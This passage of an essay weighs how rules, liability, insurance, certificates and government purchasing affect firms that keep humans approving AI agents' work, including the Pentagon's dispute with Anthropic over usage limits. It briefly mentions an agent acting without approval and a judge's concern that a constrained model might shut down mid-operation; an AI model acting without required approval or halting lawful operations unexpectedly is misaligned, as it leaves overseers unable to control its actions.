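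Inspectors must also be able to tell whether firms comply. If a firm saves 3% of revenue a year by secretly dropping human approval, and inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the fine must be at least 30% of annual revenue to make cheating unprofitable. For most breaches of the EU's AI Act, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A large firm that saved 3% by cheating would therefore break even if it paid the maximum fine every year. Regulators can also order a firm to stop using a system, which may worry it more than the fine.

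A rule requiring human approval protects cautious organisations only if the approver has to review each case. A clerk who spends five minutes on each case can approve 96 in an eight-hour day. If a rival's clerk signs 2,000 a day without reading them, the rival pays about a twentieth as much per approval and still complies with a rule that requires only a human signature.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

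Airlines have kept a costly human role under a rule that meets these conditions fairly well. EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in all jets and in most other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Autopilots already do much of the flying, so removing the second pilot would be an obvious way to save money.

Suppose second pilots cost 3% of an airline's revenue and its profit margin is 4% (both figures are invented). If only this airline kept two pilots and its rivals passed their savings on to passengers, its margin would fall to 1%. If every airline must have two, its margin stays at 4%, and a passenger pays about $6 of a $200 fare for the second pilot. Foreign airlines can't easily avoid the requirement, because a flight to Paris has to land there, and the number of pilots is easy to check.

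Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this idea. *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) used interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments to test whether it would meet a demanding standard, being as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls throughout.

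They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate this, largely because the second pilot does several jobs that machines can't yet do as well. One is noticing when the other pilot falls ill, which took about 90 seconds on average in one simulation. A colleague can pick up signs such as sweating or odd decisions, and existing sensors are less accurate. A colleague also catches mistakes. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

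A sleeping pilot is also a poor substitute for one who is awake, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking, and the researchers doubted that a pilot would wait that long before helping in an emergency. Toilet breaks are another problem, since healthy pilots need one about every two hours and the solo periods would last two to two and a half hours.

The study doesn't prove that reduced crews are dangerous. One of its experiments had few participants, and its conclusion applies only to current cockpits because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they plan to build. EASA accepted the conclusion and will now focus on having new cockpit technology proven on flights with two pilots. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research before it recommends flying large airliners with one pilot.

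This approach puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the person. Most firms that decline to deploy agents have no such protection, because a rival can give an agent access to a bank account without first showing that it is as safe as a clerk.

The financial incentive to drop the two-pilot rule may also be smaller than it looks. Rutten and colleagues expect little economic benefit from letting one pilot sleep unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' working hours, while new equipment and training would cost money. The rule has therefore not yet been tested against the much larger savings that a safe one-pilot or pilotless airliner might bring.

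### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to a general rule of this kind, but it protects human approval much less than the two-pilot rule does. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a state benefit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must appoint people with suitable training and authority to oversee them.

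These duties don't generally require a person to approve each action, so a firm can comply by having someone monitor an agent. Because paying suppliers is not on the high-risk list, the Act would do little for the cautious firm in the invoice example. It offers more protection to a cautious bank deciding on loans, because the bank's competitors will also have to pay for oversight.

EU data-protection law adds a stricter limit. With some exceptions, it forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that the ban can cover a credit agency's automated score if the lender relies on it heavily. A lender therefore can't necessarily avoid the ban by having an employee approve automated recommendations without reviewing them.

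The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the Council of the EU's press release of 29 June, *Artificial Intelligence*, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The member states approved the change five weeks before the original deadline. A firm that had paid for compliance gained no advantage over rivals that waited, which have at least 16 more months to comply.

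The amended law may also give early adopters a lasting advantage. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone high-risk systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless someone substantially modifies them later. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that deploys an AI recruiter in 2027 could therefore have lower costs than a cautious one that waits until 2028. This advantage may not last long for agents, because their makers change them often, but that depends largely on what regulators count as a substantial modification.

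The changes also exempt machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements, though the European Commission can add AI requirements to the separate machinery rules. They narrow the definition of a safety component, but it still covers systems whose failure would endanger people's health. The Council presented the package as a step towards "a more competitive European Union", so competitive pressure can weaken the rules meant to protect firms from it.

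### Professionals who must sign

In some professions the law already requires a qualified person to take responsibility for finished work. American engineers, for example, generally may not put their official seal on plans unless they prepared or supervised them. A rival that wants to sell building designs produced entirely by agents still needs an engineer who will risk their licence on them. This protects cautious engineering firms better than a small fine would, because an engineer who loses a licence loses years of future earnings.

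American federal rules require a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry into the contents of each court filing before signing it. Lawyers can use AI to draft a filing, but they are responsible for what it writes. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Such rules rarely limit how many documents one professional can sign, so professionals using AI may still sign more documents and check each one less carefully. The rules also vary between places, and governments can relax them. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. If the trial goes well, doctors elsewhere who insist on reviewing every renewal may find it harder to justify their fees.

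### Making firms pay for failures

Liability raises *h* by making firms pay for the harm they cause others. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. California's suit against OpenAI could show how far developers are responsible for much larger harm.

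In Europe, a new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of data from a defect don't have to prove that the maker was careless. Businesses that lose money because of a faulty agent can't claim under it. The directive mainly affects the companies that make AI, but if they raise prices to cover the risk, the adopter's saving *g* shrinks.

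Liability is a weak deterrent for firms that can't pay for the damage they cause. Suppose an agent has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but a firm with $10 million in assets can lose no more than $10 million, so its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year. A larger competitor that could pay in full faces the whole $1 million. Strict liability may therefore leave the most dangerous work to small firms with few assets, unless the law also makes them buy enough insurance.

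### Insurers' exclusions and discounts

Older liability policies often don't mention AI, so they may cover it by default, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Many firms may therefore already be insured against agent failures. This favours adopters, because cautious firms help pay for their claims. Suppose 100 similar firms buy the same policy, half of them use agents, and those agents cause insured claims worth 1% of each adopter's revenue a year. An insurer that doesn't ask about AI has to charge all 100 firms an extra 0.5% of revenue to cover those claims, so the cautious firms pay for half of them.

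If the insurer charged only the adopters, they would pay 1% and other firms would pay nothing. In the worked example, when insurance covers all the losses and every firm pays the same price, *h* is 0 and restraint has a net cost of 3.5%. If each firm pays for its own risk instead, *h* rises to 1% and the net cost falls to 2.5%.

Insurers have begun to change their policies, but the changes do not clearly reward firms for avoiding autonomous agents. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard insurance forms, introduced optional exclusions for injuries, property damage and some other harms arising from generative AI. The definition, as quoted in Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any trained system able to "create content or responses". That includes a chatbot that drafts letters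 for a clerk to check. A firm that uses only supervised AI could therefore lose the same cover as one that lets agents run its warehouse.

The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and cover professional mistakes. According to Insurance Journal, it applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else used AI to make content. An accounting firm that bans AI could therefore lack cover if it failed to notice that a client's invoice was AI-generated.

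By July 2026 nobody knew how widely insurers would use these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects rapid adoption, although some insurers may prefer to cover AI for a higher premium. Insurers have reason to act because AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher. *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, suggests that other policies, such as cyber or property insurance, could still cover lost business when an AI-run logistics system fails.

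Insurance discounts for cautious firms seem to be small and rare so far. Kovrr's *Receive Up to a 20% Discount on Your AI Insurance Premium* advertises lower premiums for firms that use its software to measure and monitor their AI risks. A firm with $50 million in revenue that pays $50,000 for AI insurance would save at most $10,000, or 0.02% of its revenue. Firms also get this discount for monitoring their AI, not for declining to deploy agents.

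### Certificates and official advice

A certificate can raise *q* by helping customers tell careful firms from careless ones. The best-known candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. Armilla's *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* (2025) describes using this certification to decide whom to insure, though Armilla sells AI insurance and so has an interest in promoting the idea.

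The standard requires an organisation to assess its AI risks and manage them systematically. It doesn't require human approval, so a bank that only lets AI draft letters and one that lets agents move money could both be certified. Customers who want a person in charge would have to ask for that separately.

AIUC-1, a newer certificate, covers the agent itself. Auditors examine a product every year and retest it every quarter, according to the security specialist Zeltser, who advises buyers to ask for the latest results. AIUC, the start-up behind the certificate, combines certification with insurance. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that this pushes AI sellers towards better practices and gives businesses a reason to adopt agents before their competitors do.

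That could improve safety but hurt firms that decline agents. If certification makes an agent half as likely to fail, the adopters' *h* falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the net cost of restraint in the worked example rises from 2.5% to 3%. Customers may also stop paying extra for human approval once rivals can show them a certificate.

Official advice currently supports cautious firms more directly. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released on 1 May with the Australian Signals Directorate and other allies, tells organisations to keep agents to low-risk work. It also says that a person should approve high-impact actions, such as deleting important records, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It advises organisations to put containing risks and being able to reverse mistakes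 ahead of efficiency gains until standards improve.

The guidance is not binding, so rivals that ignore it keep their savings. Someone harmed by an agent could still cite it in court as evidence of what a reasonable firm would have done. The guidance also helps a cautious manager explain to shareholders why the firm has not moved faster.

However, the agencies are not telling firms to refuse agents. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with low-risk uses and expanding from there. In August, after an agent acted without approval, it advised individuals to have a person review and approve what agents do. Its advice is therefore more consistent with confining or delaying agents than with refusing them permanently.

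### The US government as a civilian customer

Governments can also reward caution through what they buy. The main rule for American civilian agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train the staff who run them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal decisions. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI.

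These requirements favour suppliers whose products keep people involved over suppliers whose products make decisions that can't be explained or reversed. The advantage is limited, because senior officials can waive the requirements and many agents do work that isn't high-impact. M-25-21 also tells agencies to use more AI, and a supplier that offered none would gain nothing from it.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

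The Pentagon has moved towards punishing suppliers that limit how their AI is used. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days, according to Defense One (2026). R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes his instruction to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

This put Anthropic in a difficult position because it was one of four companies to which the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports that Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI is not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic's refusal on weapons was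 restraint for safety reasons, although it limited what a customer could do rather than Anthropic's own use of agents.

On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

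Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. But the terms OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its AI for all lawful purposes, and barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, including Directive 3000.09, so OpenAI's limit is weaker than the one Anthropic wanted. Because OpenAI agreed so quickly, the Pentagon still had access to an advanced model after Anthropic refused.

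### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and called the government's record justifying its actions "slim".

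An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

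Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

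If both rulings stand, a supplier that sets limits can lose the Pentagon as a customer, but not every company that sells to the Pentagon. That difference could decide whether the supplier survives. A hypothetical supplier might earn 2% of its revenue from the Pentagon and 30% from companies that also do defence work. Losing the Pentagon would cost it 2% of its revenue, but it could lose 32% if all those companies were also banned from buying from it.

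Trump's June memorandum on military AI extends the government's demands to other suppliers. It requires national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, restrict or secretly change an AI system that their missions depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though exceptions can last up to a year. A supplier can still decline to sell, but it would struggle to enforce limits after a sale.

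The government's supporters object to giving companies a veto. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not become part of military systems and then decide which lawful operations those systems can support. This concern is fair when a model might stop working during an operation. It is a weaker reason to punish a company that states its limits in advance, because the government can buy from another supplier. A contract could forbid sudden shutdowns without requiring the supplier to accept every lawful use.

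### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The Pentagon contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. The full $200 million would have been about 1.4% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue the company reported in February 2026. Anthropic says the designation as a whole cost it billions of dollars in business. The appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April and described the harm as "a relatively contained risk", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

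In November Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). This shows that a leading developer could survive losing the Pentagon's business, but not that its refusal helped. Anthropic had some of the best models on the market, and investors may have valued it highly despite the dispute. Judge Lin had also blocked the ban on contractors for most of the year, so the offering is weak evidence of what a lasting ban would have done.

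Some people did reward the company by downloading its Claude app, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store in the days after the ban. But nobody knows how many of them later paid for it, or would have paid without the ban.

A smaller supplier would probably have more trouble. A maker of drone navigation software that depended on the Pentagon for 60% of its revenue could hardly refuse its terms and stay in business. Anthropic warned in its October request that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing such demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

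### Do such rules protect the wrong people?

Rules that keep people in a process also protect those people's jobs and the firms that already employ them. Pilots' unions, for instance, are among the firmest opponents of smaller crews. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, argues that putting economic gains first tends to harm flight safety. Its members would lose work if airlines needed fewer pilots. That interest doesn't make the unions wrong, and Rutten and colleagues, who don't represent pilots, reached a similar conclusion about current cockpits.

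Compliance costs can protect large firms from smaller competitors. If documenting an AI system costs €500,000, that is 1% of revenue for a firm with €50 million in revenue, but 0.01% for one with €5 billion. Legislators could exempt small firms, but those firms could then use agents freely and undercut everybody else. The EU has mostly avoided this by simplifying compliance. According to Orrick, the amended AI Act extends simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines to more companies with fewer than 750 employees. These companies must still provide human oversight.

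### Do they hold back useful tools?

A rule that requires human approval can become harmful if agents get good enough. Suppose reviewers catch half of an agent's mistakes but wrongly change 0.2% of its correct decisions. The table shows the number of errors in 10,000 decisions.

| Agent's error rate | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 70 |
| 0.4% | 40 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 25 |

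At an error rate of 0.1%, human approval makes the results worse, and a law that still required approval would hurt the people it was meant to protect. Regulators can avoid this by requiring a level of safety and periodically reviewing what it takes to reach it. In aviation, for example, many airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that new jets could fly safely without a flight engineer, and the job gradually disappeared.

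The same approach is harder with agents because firms disclose few of their agents' failures, whereas aviation authorities investigate crashes in detail and have decades of data. Without better reporting, a regulator could keep requiring a human role for years after it had stopped being useful, or drop the requirement too early because of lobbying.

### Will the work move abroad?

Strict rules could lead firms to move work to countries without them. Arba Kokalari, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the changes to the AI Act, presented simpler rules as a way to keep technology companies in Europe, according to HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*. Most of the oversight duties have not taken effect, so there is little evidence yet about how many companies would leave because of them.

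Legislators can make rules harder to avoid by regulating what firms sell in a country rather than where they do the work. The EU's AI Act already applies to some foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. A bank in Singapore that uses AI to assess the creditworthiness of people in Germany can't avoid the Act just by keeping its computers at home.

This doesn't help a German manufacturer that sells ordinary goods in competition with foreign firms. Even if Germany required all its manufacturers to have a person approve payments, foreign rivals could let agents run their accounts and sell for less. The EU is introducing a charge on imports such as steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them, which inspectors can estimate. But inspectors could not tell from a crate of machine parts whether a clerk or an agent had paid the maker's suppliers.
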